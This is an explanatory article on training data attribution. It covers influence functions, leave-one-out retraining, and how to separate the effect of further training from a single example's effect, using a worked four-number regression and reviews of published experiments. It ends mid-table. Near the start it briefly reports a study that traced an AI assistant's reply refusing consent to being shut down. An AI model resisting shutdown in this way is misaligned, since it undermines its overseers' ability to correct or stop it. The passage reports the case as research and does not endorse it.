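# Separating the effect of further training from the effect of a single training example in data attribution

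## Attributing a model's output to its training examples

Training data attribution scores each of a model's training examples by how much a given output of the model depends on it. The output may be a chatbot's reply or a predicted label, but in research it is most often the size of the model's error on one test example. Developers use the scores to trace a behaviour to the data behind it, or to catch test questions that leaked into the training set.

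Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, searched for the training text that most increased the likelihood of a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a language model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages had little to do with the subject but shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing".

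The true attribution score of a training example isn't known, so researchers need an experiment to check their estimates against. One option is to continue training the finished model without the example and measure how its output changes, but most finished models would change with more training even if the example were kept.

### How a network trains, and when it stops

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. The loss $L(z_i,\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on training example $z_i$, and the total training loss adds this up over all $n$ examples. The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by moving every parameter a little way against its slope. Barez, Wu and colleagues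 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one such step, on a single example $z_m$, as

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta_t \nabla_\theta L(z_m,\theta^t),$$

where the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the length of the step.

In practice, each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples. A full pass through the training data is called an epoch. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run. It sets the order of the examples, and so which ones share a batch, and it can also set the initial parameters when training starts from scratch. Two runs on the same data with different seeds end with different parameters.

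Training has converged when the gradient of the total training loss is zero. The gradients of individual examples may not be zero, but they cancel out. A step on one batch still moves the parameters slightly, but steps on other batches move them back, so further training does not change them on average.

Developers seldom train a network that far, according to Grosse and colleagues, because it is expensive and risks overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data and does worse on new data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compared stopping about 10% above the converged loss with stopping 2% above it, which the paper took as closer to common practice. Its fitted formulas predict that stopping earlier reaches the same loss with 65% less compute, because the developer trains a model 2.7 times as large for far fewer steps. Later research changed this recipe.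 *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, reports that model size and the amount of training text should grow roughly in proportion, and that many large models had trained on too little text for their size. Under either recipe, training ends when the compute budget runs out, whatever the gradient is at that point.

A model described as "trained until convergence" may still improve with further training. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) describes runs that an automatic rule ended because the loss seemed to have stopped improving. When the researchers increased the rule's patience (how long it waits for an improvement), the loss fell much further.

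A loss can level off without the gradient reaching zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, found that in large networks the training loss settles while the parameters never reach a point of zero gradient. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured the size of the gradient during training. With good optimisers, it shrank on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and for the language model BERT. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, another language model, and it grew on the large image collection ImageNet, although the loss was still improving in both cases. We should therefore expect a finished network's parameters to change if its training resumes.

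### What did this example contribute?

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, frame attribution as a counterfactual question about how the model's predictions would change if a training example had not been there. The direct way to answer it is leave-one-out retraining from scratch, which means deleting the example, training a new model from the original starting parameters, and comparing its test output with that of a model trained on all the data. The difference is the example's contribution over the whole course of training. Researchers still treat leave-one-out retraining as a target, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that they usually justify a new attribution method by its agreement with experiments such as this one.

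The leave-one-out experiment takes a lot of compute because every training example needs its own training run. It is also noisy, since changing the random seed also changes the test output, which can easily hide the effect of one example among thousands. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines the leave-one-out score as an average over the randomness of training, which further multiplies the number of runs.

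*LoRIF* (2026) illustrates how much training a leave-one-out experiment can require. It used GPT2-small, a small language model by current standards, and only 1,024 training sequences, 50 of which were chosen at random to be left out one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 models. Within a seed, all 51 runs shared their starting parameters, example order and division into batches, so the missing sequence was the only intended difference. Pairing the runs this way helps but isn't necessary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) drew the seeds of the full and leave-one-out models independently, for a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, and still found a clear leave-one-out signal after averaging over enough seeds.

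### When only the finished model is at hand

Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, and it also requires the original training procedure, which many people who want to study the model do not have. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access, all of which assume that the investigator has the training data.

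| Level of access | What the investigator has besides the data | What the investigator can do | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm available | The full training procedure | Retrain from scratch on changed data | The training algorithm |
| Checkpoints available | Parameters or gradients saved during training, and details such as learning rates | Trace an example's effect along the original run | The course of training |
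| Final model only | The finished parameters | Continue training from those parameters, or estimate the result from gradients | The finished model |

The first two usually apply when the people doing the attribution also trained the model. The third usually applies to someone who downloads a model from a platform such as Hugging Face, but it also applies to a developer who owns the training procedure and cannot afford to run it again.

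An investigator who has only the final model cannot, as Wei and colleagues put it, "go back in time" to find out what an example contributed. But the investigator can train the model further on the training set with that example removed. This leave-one-out run measures something different, which is how sensitive the final model is to the presence of that example. Wei and colleagues propose further training, adjusted for the effect of the training itself and averaged over seeds, as the gold standard for this setting. The seed affects the result less here than in retraining from scratch, because every run starts from the same parameters and only the order of the examples varies.

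Sensitivity is a local measure related to contribution, but it can be low for an example that contributed a lot. Suppose a network has learned an example so thoroughly that its loss on it is almost zero. The gradient of that loss is then usually tiny, and a short period of further training without the example will hardly change the network, even if it learned some fact only from that example. Wei and colleagues concede that sensitivity may be hard to measure in such a case. They also leave open how long the further training should last. A run that is too short may have no measurable effect, while a long one may change the parameters so much that the result no longer applies to the model the investigator started with.

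Experiments by Wei and colleagues on two small regression datasets, one on the strength of concrete and one on the energy efficiency of buildings, provide some evidence that the distinction matters. They computed attribution scores from the gradients of the finished networks and compared them with the results of further training and of leave-one-out retraining from scratch. The scores resembled the further-training results, in several cases closely, but were almost uncorrelated with the retraining results. This evidence is indirect because each experiment was compared with the gradient scores, not with the other experiment. Still, if further training and retraining had ranked the examples alike, the scores could hardly have matched only one of them.

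### The sign of a score

Both experiments produce a score by subtraction, but papers differ on the order. Here, the score is the test output without the example minus the test output with it. When the test output is a loss, a positive score means the loss is higher without the example, so the example was helpful, and a negative score means it was harmful.

Wei and colleagues studied a network that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, using 2018 records of people in Massachusetts. One test example was a 61-year-old man with a job in shipping who did earn more than that. Of the 100 training examples they scored, the most helpful was a 38-year-old construction labourer who also earned more, and the most harmful was an 84-year-old metalworker who earned less. Helpful examples tend to share the test example's label, but they need not. Koh and Liang trained a classifier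 to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that many of the harmful training images for a test image of a 7 were also 7s.

### Influence functions, and the case with nothing to correct

Since even one run per example is too many for a large model, much of the field relies on a formula, the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought into machine learning from robust statistics. It starts from parameters $\theta^*$ at which training has converged, so that the gradients of all the examples cancel. Take example $z_i$ away and the remaining gradients no longer cancel: what is left over is the gradient of $z_i$ with its sign reversed. The parameters have to shift until the balance returns. How far they shift depends on the curvature of the total training loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move, which a matrix $H$ called the Hessian records. Where the curvature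 is strong, a short move is enough. To a first approximation, removing $z_i$ changes the parameters by the inverse curvature times the gradient, and multiplying by the gradient of the test output $g$ gives the predicted score:

$$\Delta\theta \approx H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^*), \qquad \text{score}_i \approx \nabla_\theta g(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^*).$$

Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of giving an example more weight, so their scores have the opposite sign and a helpful example has a negative score. The first step of the derivation assumes that training has converged, so that the gradients cancel. If they do not, the gradient that remains after removing $z_i$ includes a contribution from the rest of the data, which would have moved the parameters with or without $z_i$.

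Koh and Liang also assume that the total training loss is strictly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, and has at most one lowest point. Linear and logistic regression usually meet this condition. Wei and colleagues explain why such models pose no problem for further training. An optimiser that runs to the end reaches the bottom of the bowl wherever it starts. Deleting an example changes the bowl's shape slightly and moves the bottom, but there is still only one, so retraining from scratch and further training both reach it. Contribution and sensitivity are therefore equal. The finished parameters already lie at the bottom of the original bowl, so more training on the full dataset doesn't move them, and any change that a leave-one-out run produces is due to the missing example.

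The formula works well under these conditions. Koh and Liang tested it on a logistic regression model that recognises handwritten digits. They chose one test image that the model had misclassified and the 500 training examples with the largest predicted influence on it. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the changes they measured by removing each example and retraining.

The argument fails for deep networks for two reasons. First, a deep network's loss usually has many local optima, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* explains, so retraining from scratch may produce different parameters from the original run. Second, if the original training stopped before the gradient reached zero, a leave-one-out run that continues from the trained parameters changes the test output both because the example is missing and because the model has trained further.

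## A four-number regression that was stopped early

A training set of four numbers is enough to show how these two causes mix. The training examples are $y = 1, 2, 3$ and $6$, and the model has a single parameter $\theta$, which is its prediction for every example. The loss on each example is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, and the training loss is the sum of the four. The gradient of each example's loss is $\theta - y$, which is how far the prediction is above $y$. The four gradients sum to zero at the mean of the data, $\theta = 3$, so training converges there.

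Suppose the developer stopped early, at $\theta = 2$. The gradients there are $1, 0, -1$ and $-4$, which sum to $-4$. The test output is $\theta$. An investigator who has only this finished model trains it for one more gradient step, with a step size of 0.1. On the full dataset, the step moves $\theta$ from 2 to 2.4. In a leave-one-out run, the investigator takes the same step but omits one gradient from the sum.

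| Example left out | Sum of the remaining gradients | $\theta$ after the step | Unadjusted score | Full-dataset subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 2.4 | | |
| $y = 1$ | −5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| $y = 2$ | −4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $y = 3$ | −3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| $y = 6$ | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.4 |

The unadjusted score is the test output after the leave-one-out run minus the original model's test output, 2. Full-dataset subtraction replaces the 2 with 2.4, the test output after the full-dataset run.

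The example $y = 2$ has no effect on this step, although its unadjusted score is large. It lies at the current prediction, so its gradient is zero and $\theta$ ends at 2.4 with or without it. The example $y = 6$ has an unadjusted score of zero, but it is the reason the model moves at all, because the gradients of the other three examples cancel. Without it, $\theta$ ends where it started. The score is zero because it compares that endpoint with the starting value instead of with 2.4, where $\theta$ ends when $y = 6$ is included.

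Training for longer would not reveal the mistake. The other three examples average 2, so a run without $y = 6$ stays at 2 even after a thousand steps, and the unadjusted score stays at 0. The full-dataset run approaches 3.

The adjusted scores in the last column equal $0.1(2-y)$, the step size times each example's gradient. A positive score means $\theta$ ends higher without the example, so the example was lowering the prediction. Examples below the current prediction have positive scores, those above it have negative scores, and the score for $y = 6$ has the largest magnitude.

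### Splitting the unadjusted score

Write $\theta^f$ for the finished model's parameters, $\theta_{\text{full}}$ for the parameters after the full-dataset run and $\theta_{-i}$ for those after the run without example $i$. Adding and subtracting the test output of the full-dataset run gives

$$g(\theta_{-i}) - g(\theta^f) = \big[g(\theta_{\text{full}}) - g(\theta^f)\big] + \big[g(\theta_{-i}) - g(\theta_{\text{full}})\big].$$

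The left side is the unadjusted score. The first bracket is the effect of further training alone, and the second is the example's own effect. For $y = 6$ the equation is $0 = 0.4 - 0.4$, and for $y = 2$ it is $0.4 = 0.4 + 0$. The equation follows from algebra, so it holds for any model, test output and run length, provided the two runs have the same length and settings.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call the effect of extended training "simply a nuisance". In their example, a partly trained classifier separates two classes of points. When they remove one point in a corner and resume training, the boundary between the classes shifts everywhere, because the classifier is still learning to fit the other points. An influence function for the removed point predicts a change only near that point.

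Real runs also depend on the seed. Suppose the investigator updates $\theta$ on the four numbers one at a time instead of adding up their gradients, again starting from $\theta = 2$ with a step size of 0.1. In the order 1, 2, 3, 6, one pass ends at about 2.42. In the reverse order, it ends at about 2.27. This difference of 0.14 comes from the order alone, and it is larger than the 0.1 change in the single-step result from removing $y = 1$ or $y = 3$.

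With a bar for the average over seeds, the unadjusted score from one run becomes

$$g(\theta_{-i}) - g(\theta^f) = \underbrace{\bar g_{\text{full}} - g(\theta^f)}_{\text{further training alone}} + \underbrace{\bar g_{-i} - \bar g_{\text{full}}}_{\text{the example's effect}} + \underbrace{g(\theta_{-i}) - \bar g_{-i}}_{\text{run noise}}.$$

The example's effect in this equation is the sensitivity that Wei and colleagues propose as the gold standard. Averaging over many seeds reduces the run noise but not the effect of further training alone, which still has to be subtracted. The output of a single full-dataset run is also noisy, and Wei and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean over the leave-one-out runs instead.

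### The same split in gradients

For a short run, the split can be written in terms of gradients. Let $G = \sum_j \nabla_\theta L(z_j,\theta^f)$ be the total gradient at the finished parameters. One step of size $\eta$ on the full dataset changes the parameters by $-\eta G$. Without example $i$, the change is $-\eta\,(G - \nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^f))$. A small change in the parameters changes the test output by approximately the inner product of that change with the test output's gradient, so

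$$g(\theta_{-i}) - g(\theta^f) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta g(\theta^f)^\top G \;+\; \eta\,\nabla_\theta g(\theta^f)^\top \nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^f).$$

The part with $G$ is the same for every training example $i$. The rest is the step size times the gradient product score, often called Grad-Dot, the inner product of the example's loss gradient and the test output's gradient. In the four-number case the test output is $\theta$, whose gradient is 1, so the scores are $1, 0, -1$ and $-4$. The approximation is exact there because the test output is a linear function of the parameter.

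Wei and colleagues derive the gradient product score slightly differently. They replace the training loss with its straight-line approximation around $\theta^f$ and add a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$, for moving far from the finished parameters. Minimising the sum gives a single step against the gradient, with step size $1/\lambda$. $G$ cancels in the difference between the solutions with and without the example. The derivation does not require convergence or a convex loss, but the run must be short, because over a longer run the gradients change, and so does the example's own effect.

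Koh and Liang found the same structure for a Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature and so jumps straight to the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. In their notation the training loss is an average, with gradient $\bar G = G/n$ and Hessian $H$, and an example's weight changes by a small amount $\epsilon$. The step is then approximately

$$-H^{-1}\bar G \;-\; \epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^f).$$

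The part with $\bar G$ is again the same for every example, and the influence function predicts only the other part. Removing an example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

Koh and Liang get this clean split by dropping the terms in which $\epsilon$ multiplies the remaining gradient $\bar G$. Those terms are small if training has almost converged and the dataset is large, but this regression was stopped early and has only four numbers. A Newton step from $\theta = 2$ lands on 3 with or without $y = 3$ in the dataset, because the mean of 1, 2 and 6 is also 3. The example's effect is therefore 0, but the influence formula gives $-1/4$, the example's gradient divided by the total curvature. Full-dataset subtraction gives the correct answer here because it removes the effect of further training from the measured outputs and does not rely on the formula.

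### How large the effect of further training can be

The factor $1/n$ also explains why a nearly finished model can still have this problem. One example contributes one gradient, while $G$ is the sum of the gradients of all the examples. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples and their average gradient has shrunk to a thousandth the size of a typical single gradient. $G$ is then still 50 times the size of one example's gradient. If the test output is about equally sensitive to changes along $G$ and along that example's gradient, the effect of further training alone is 50 times the effect of removing the example. Shorter runs or smaller steps do not help, since they shrink both effects in the same proportion.

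Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits for 500,000 steps, but it had not finished training. Another 500,000 steps, with no example removed, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

The effect of further training disappears at convergence. If the developer of the four-number model had trained to $\theta = 3$, the gradients would be $2, 1, 0$ and $-3$, which sum to zero, so the full-dataset run would leave $\theta$ at 3. The leave-one-out runs would end at 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 and 2.7. The unadjusted scores would be $0.2, 0.1, 0$ and $-0.3$, and full-dataset subtraction would give the same numbers. An investigator can therefore check whether the adjustment matters before starting any leave-one-out runs, by training further on the full dataset with a few seeds and seeing whether the average test output changes.

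### Which uses of the scores suffer

For a single test output, further training alone adds the same number to every training example's score, so it doesn't change their order. Both the unadjusted and adjusted scores rank the four examples in the order 1, 2, 3, 6, from highest to lowest. Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, is therefore unaffected. Pearson correlation is also unaffected, because it measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, regardless of where that line crosses the axis. Both the unadjusted and adjusted scores have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1 with the gradient product scores.

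*LoRIF* used this kind of safe measure in its leave-one-out experiment, although it retrained its models from scratch. It computed the Spearman correlation over the 50 removed sequences for each test text, then averaged these correlations over the test texts.

Run noise is more harmful here because it differs between leave-one-out runs and can change how the examples rank, even for a single test output.

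Full-dataset subtraction does change the ranking by absolute value, which an investigator would use to find the most influential examples regardless of direction. The unadjusted scores put $y = 1$ first and $y = 6$ last, while the adjusted scores put $y = 6$ first. Subtraction also changes the cosine similarity with the gradient product scores. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two lists of scores divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 only if one list is a positive multiple of the other. For the unadjusted scores, the inner product is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ and the lengths are $\sqrt{0.5}$ and $\sqrt{18}$, so the cosine similarity is $0.2/3$, or about 0.07. After subtraction it is 1.

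Wei and colleagues chose cosine similarity as their main measure because gradient formulas are supposed to predict the signs and relative sizes of the scores as well as their order. They describe it as more demanding than Pearson correlation, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every prediction. Their results therefore depend on how well they remove the effect of further training. A study that reports Pearson correlation separately for each test output would get the same result whether or not it subtracted that effect.

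The sign errors are easiest to see when the test output is a loss. With the same squared-error loss as before, the original model has a loss of 2 on each of two test examples, $y = 4$ and $y = 0$. The full-dataset run moves $\theta$ towards 4 and away from 0, which lowers the first loss to 1.28 and raises the second to 2.88.

| Example left out | Test $y=4$: unadjusted | Test $y=4$: adjusted | Test $y=4$: gradient product | Test $y=0$: unadjusted | Test $y=0$: adjusted | Test $y=0$: gradient product |
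|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 1$ | −0.875 | −0.155 | −2 | 1.125 | 0.245 | 2 |
| $y = 2$ | −0.720 | 0 | 0 | 0.880 | 0 | 0 |
| $y = 3$ | −0.555 | 0.165 | 2 | 0.645 | −0.235 | −2 |
| $y = 6$ | 0 | 0.720 | 8 | 0 | −0.880 | −8 |

For the test example $y = 4$, no unadjusted score is positive, so no training example looks helpful. The adjusted scores identify $y = 3$ and $y = 6$ as helpful, which makes sense, since both pull the prediction up towards 4. For $y = 0$, the unadjusted scores have the opposite error, and no training example looks harmful.

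Pooling unadjusted scores across test outputs can be misleading. Within each of the two test examples, the unadjusted scores have a Pearson correlation of more than 0.99 with the gradient product scores, but the correlation falls to 0.07 when all eight pairs are pooled. It falls because further training shifted one group of four scores down by 0.72 and the other up by 0.88, regardless of the training example. With the adjusted scores, the pooled correlation is 0.99. Averaging is less risky than pooling. If each training example's score is an average over the same test outputs, the shifts add the same amount to every average, so the ranking doesn't change.

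*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) pooled 512 pairs, from 32 training examples and 16 test examples, into a single Pearson correlation. For each training example, the researchers continued training with that example's weight reduced and measured the loss on each test example. They then subtracted the loss on the same test example after an ordinary run of the same length. Without this subtraction, 16 different effects of further training would have entered the correlation.

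Pooling can also be less obvious, as when researchers score each training example by its effect on its own loss. Koh and Liang used these self-influence scores to find mislabelled emails in a spam dataset after flipping 10% of the labels. They computed the scores with the influence formula, which leaves out the effect of further training. Measuring self-influence by further training would involve a different test output for every example, so even the ranking would be unreliable. In the four-number case, the unadjusted self-influence scores for $y = 1, 2, 3$ and $6$ are 0.625, 0.08, −0.255 and 0, which ranks $y = 1$ first. After full-dataset subtraction, they are 0.145, 0, 0.065 and 1.52, which ranks the outlier $y = 6$ first.

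## Early tests that continued training from the finished model

The first tests of influence functions on neural networks compared the predictions with runs that continued training from the finished model with one example left out. Researchers called these runs "retraining" and used them instead of retraining from scratch because they took less compute. Three studies that shaped the debate do not report subtracting the result of a full-dataset run.

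### Koh and Liang's unfinished network

Koh and Liang used the small network whose training loss was still falling after 500,000 steps. They gave it 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits because they had to retrain it many times. They picked a test image that the model misclassified and found the 100 training examples with the largest predicted influence on its loss. For each one, they removed the example and trained for another 30,000 steps from the finished parameters. The predicted and measured changes in the test image's loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

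The influence formula divides a gradient by the curvature of the loss, which makes sense only where the loss curves upwards. This network's loss curved downwards in some directions, so Koh and Liang added 0.01 to the curvature in every direction, a correction called damping. Damping reduces the predicted parameter shift by about 1% in a direction with a curvature of 1, and by half where the curvature is 0.01. Where the curvature is −0.005, the undamped formula would move the parameters uphill, but damping makes the curvature positive.

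For their logistic regression test, Koh and Liang define the actual change as the test loss after removal minus the original model's test loss. They give no separate definition for the network, so they probably used the unadjusted score there too. They mention no control run of 30,000 steps in the paper or in the README of their released code (reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *kundajelab/influence-release*). They did train the network further on all the data, but for 500,000 steps, to check whether it had converged.

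### The appendix on non-convergence

Koh and Liang explain in an appendix why the formula could still work on an unfinished network. They split a Newton step into a shift shared by every example and a shift due to the individual example. They argue that the predicted and measured changes therefore differ only by a constant, which does not affect the correlation for a single test image. They seem to have been the first to separate the effect of further training from the effect of an example for neural networks.

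Wei and colleagues derived a more general formula that keeps the most important of the terms this argument drops. For an example removed completely, and without damping, it becomes

$$\theta_{-i}-\theta_{\text{full}} \approx H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^f) + \nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\theta^f)\,\Delta\big),$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the total training loss, $\nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\theta^f)$ is the curvature of the example's own loss, and $\Delta$ is the shift that further training on the full dataset produces. The expression in brackets approximates the example's gradient at the parameters where the full-dataset run ends, while the ordinary formula uses the gradient where the run starts. At convergence, $\Delta$ is zero and the two formulas agree.

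In the four-number regression, a Newton step on the full dataset takes $\theta$ from 2 to 3, so $\Delta = 1$. Each example's loss has a curvature of 1, so the total curvature is 4.

| Example left out | $\theta$ after the Newton step | Actual effect of the example | Ordinary formula | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 1$ | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $y = 2$ | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.25 |
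| $y = 3$ | 3.00 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| $y = 6$ | 2.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.75 |

The ordinary formula predicts an effect for $y = 3$ because this example pulls the current prediction of 2 upwards. But the full-dataset step ends at 3, where its gradient is zero, so the extra term brings the predicted effect to zero. The predictions in the last column are still too small by a constant factor, because their formula divides by the curvature of four examples when only three remain.

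Both formulas have a correlation of 1 with the actual effects here because all four examples have the same curvature. In a neural network, curvature varies between examples, so omitting the extra term can lower the correlation. Full-dataset subtraction cannot correct this error, because the term is part of the example's own effect. Incomplete training can therefore make the ordinary formula less accurate even in an experiment with a perfect control.

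### Larger networks and weaker correlations

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether Koh and Liang's result extends to larger networks. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and another with a loss near the median. For each image, they took the 40 training examples with the most predicted influence and continued training without each one in turn, for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Pearson correlations between predicted and measured effects for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with deeper networks towards the bottom.

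| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Basu and colleagues trained all these networks with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. When they trained without it, the small network's correlation for the highest-loss image fell from 0.95 to 0.41, but VGG13's correlation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.67 to 0.79. They concluded that influence estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones.

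They do not specify which output they subtracted, but they followed Koh and Liang's strategy and call the measured quantity the "change in test loss", which suggests they subtracted the original model's loss. In a comparison of earlier work, Wei and colleagues credit neither study with adjusting further training for non-convergence.

The lack of a control cannot explain the low correlations in the table. Each is for a single test image, and a shift common to every run does not change the correlation.

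Basu and colleagues' experiments on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, also make run noise an unlikely explanation. They trained small networks for 60,000 steps, using all the training examples at every step, and then for 7,500 more steps with one example missing. If the additional steps also used all the remaining examples, the runs could not have differed in the order of their examples. The Spearman correlation was only 0.51 without weight decay, compared with 0.97 with it. It also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the network from 8 units to 50. In these cases the formula was probably inaccurate. Without weight decay, the predicted size of the parameter changes was much further from the measured size than with weight decay, and the curvature matrix had no inverse until the researchers added damping.

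### The control run on ImageNet

Basu and colleagues did carry out a full-dataset run in one experiment. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, and picked two test images at random, a kit fox with a loss of 2.634 and a gila monster with a loss of 0.081. For each test image, they left out the 50 most influential training images one at a time and trained for two more epochs, about 5% of the original training time. All the correlations were below 0.15.

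They suspected that the original model had not converged, so they also trained it for two more epochs on all the images. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The image whose loss fell must be the kit fox, since the other image's loss was only 0.081 and could not have fallen that far. Basu and colleagues argue that such changes can "out-power" the effect of leaving out one image.

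These changes lower the correlation only if they differ between runs, so their size doesn't explain the low correlations. Lowering the kit fox's loss by 0.679 in all 50 runs, for example, would have left its correlation unchanged. It seems likely that the changes did differ, because the researchers report high variability in the measured effects. But a single full-dataset run can't show how much of the 0.679 was common to every run and how much was noise.

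For noise alone to reduce the Pearson correlation between perfect predictions and the measurements to about 0.15, its standard deviation would need to be about 6.6 times that of the true effects. Noise this large is plausible when each run leaves out one image in 1.2 million. In that case, averaging over many seeds would have raised the correlation, but subtracting the full-dataset run would not have. Basu and colleagues suggest removing a group of images instead, which should produce a larger effect.

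In their other check on convergence, they found an average gradient size of 20.18, compared with 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50. This comparison doesn't show how close either model was to convergence, because they averaged the gradient sizes of separate batches of 128 images. Even at convergence, individual batches can have large gradients that cancel out across batches.

The small MNIST network also provides some evidence of noise. With weight decay, the estimates were accurate for the 100 most influential training examples but much less accurate for 100 examples at the 30th percentile of predicted influence, whose scores were lower and closer together. Noise lowers accuracy more when the true effects are similar, although errors in the formula could produce the same pattern.

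The lack of a control for further training could have affected one supplementary experiment, in which Basu and colleagues used eight test images together. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for the small MNIST network and 0.15 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object. They don't say whether they pooled all the scores or averaged eight separate correlations. If they pooled the scores without adjusting them, the different effects of further training on the eight images would have influenced the result. But pooling is unlikely to be the main reason for the low CIFAR-100 figure, because the correlations for individual images were also poor.

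### Does further training match retraining from scratch?

Basu and colleagues defend further training as an approximation to retraining from scratch. They found that the two procedures produced parameters only a small distance apart, and that influence estimates correlated similarly with the results of both.

Neither comparison is conclusive. Removing one example also changes the parameters very little, so even a small distance between the procedures could be larger than the effect under study. Similar correlations are weak evidence because two sets of measurements can agree equally well with a third without agreeing closely with each other. A direct test would correlate the effects measured by further training with those measured by training from scratch, example by example.

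### A second look at the fragility result

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated parts of this work with more runs. On Iris, they trained networks of different widths and depths for 60,000 epochs and then removed the 40 training examples with the highest loss, one at a time. They repeated each experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation. They attribute the disagreement with Basu and colleagues to the earlier study's lack of statistical tests.

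Another difference between the two experiments could have hidden an effect of depth. After removing an example, Epifano and colleagues trained only the top layer, for 7,500 epochs, and calculated influence for that layer alone. As Koh and Liang point out, training the top layer with the other layers frozen is equivalent to logistic regression, which has a convex loss. Depth may therefore matter less in this experiment than when the whole network can change.

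Their results on larger problems were closer to those of Basu and colleagues. Across three networks and 10 repetitions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST. They suspected that both the formula and the measured effects were unreliable. During further training, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST. They took this jump as a sign that the model had left the minimum it had reached before.

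Epifano and colleagues do not report a run that continued training on the full dataset, so the jumps on MNIST could have occurred even if the example had not been removed. If so, the measured effect of removing an example would depend partly on when the run stopped. Several full-dataset runs with different seeds would have shown how much the final loss varied when no example was removed.

Epifano and colleagues also object to Spearman correlation as a measure of accuracy. In one MNIST experiment, its absolute value was about 0.85 even though the predicted and measured effects differed greatly in size. An uncorrected effect of further training could produce this pattern, since it shifts all the measured effects without changing their order. They do not test this explanation or specify which output they subtracted to obtain the "true" differences.

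### What later work revised

Koh and Liang presented their network result as a match with leave-one-out retraining, but their experiment continued training from the finished model instead of retraining from scratch. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* cites several later studies in which influence estimates poorly predicted the results of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues attributed the mismatch to five sources, including incomplete training.

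Koh and Liang accepted further training as a stand-in for retraining from scratch, as did Basu and colleagues. Epifano and colleagues used it too, but questioned whether the approximation holds for large models and datasets. Wei and colleagues instead treat it as a measure of the finished model's sensitivity that needs adjustment and averaging over seeds. The need for these corrections partly supports Epifano and colleagues' suspicion of the validation procedure. It also means that, without repeated runs, we cannot tell how much of the error behind Basu and colleagues' low correlations came from the influence formula and how much from the measurements.

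## Two-stage retraining and an objective that removes the drift

Bae and colleagues tried to find out why influence estimates disagree with leave-one-out retraining. They built a chain of experiments that starts with retraining from scratch, changes one thing at a time, and ends with the influence estimate. The difference between each experiment and the next is one part of the mismatch.

| Part of the mismatch | What changes at this step |
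|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | The run starts from the finished parameters instead of the original starting parameters |
| Proximity gap | The objective gains a penalty for moving far from the finished parameters |
| Non-convergence gap | A penalty for changing the model's predictions replaces the training loss |
| Linearisation error | Simple approximations around the finished parameters replace the network and its loss |
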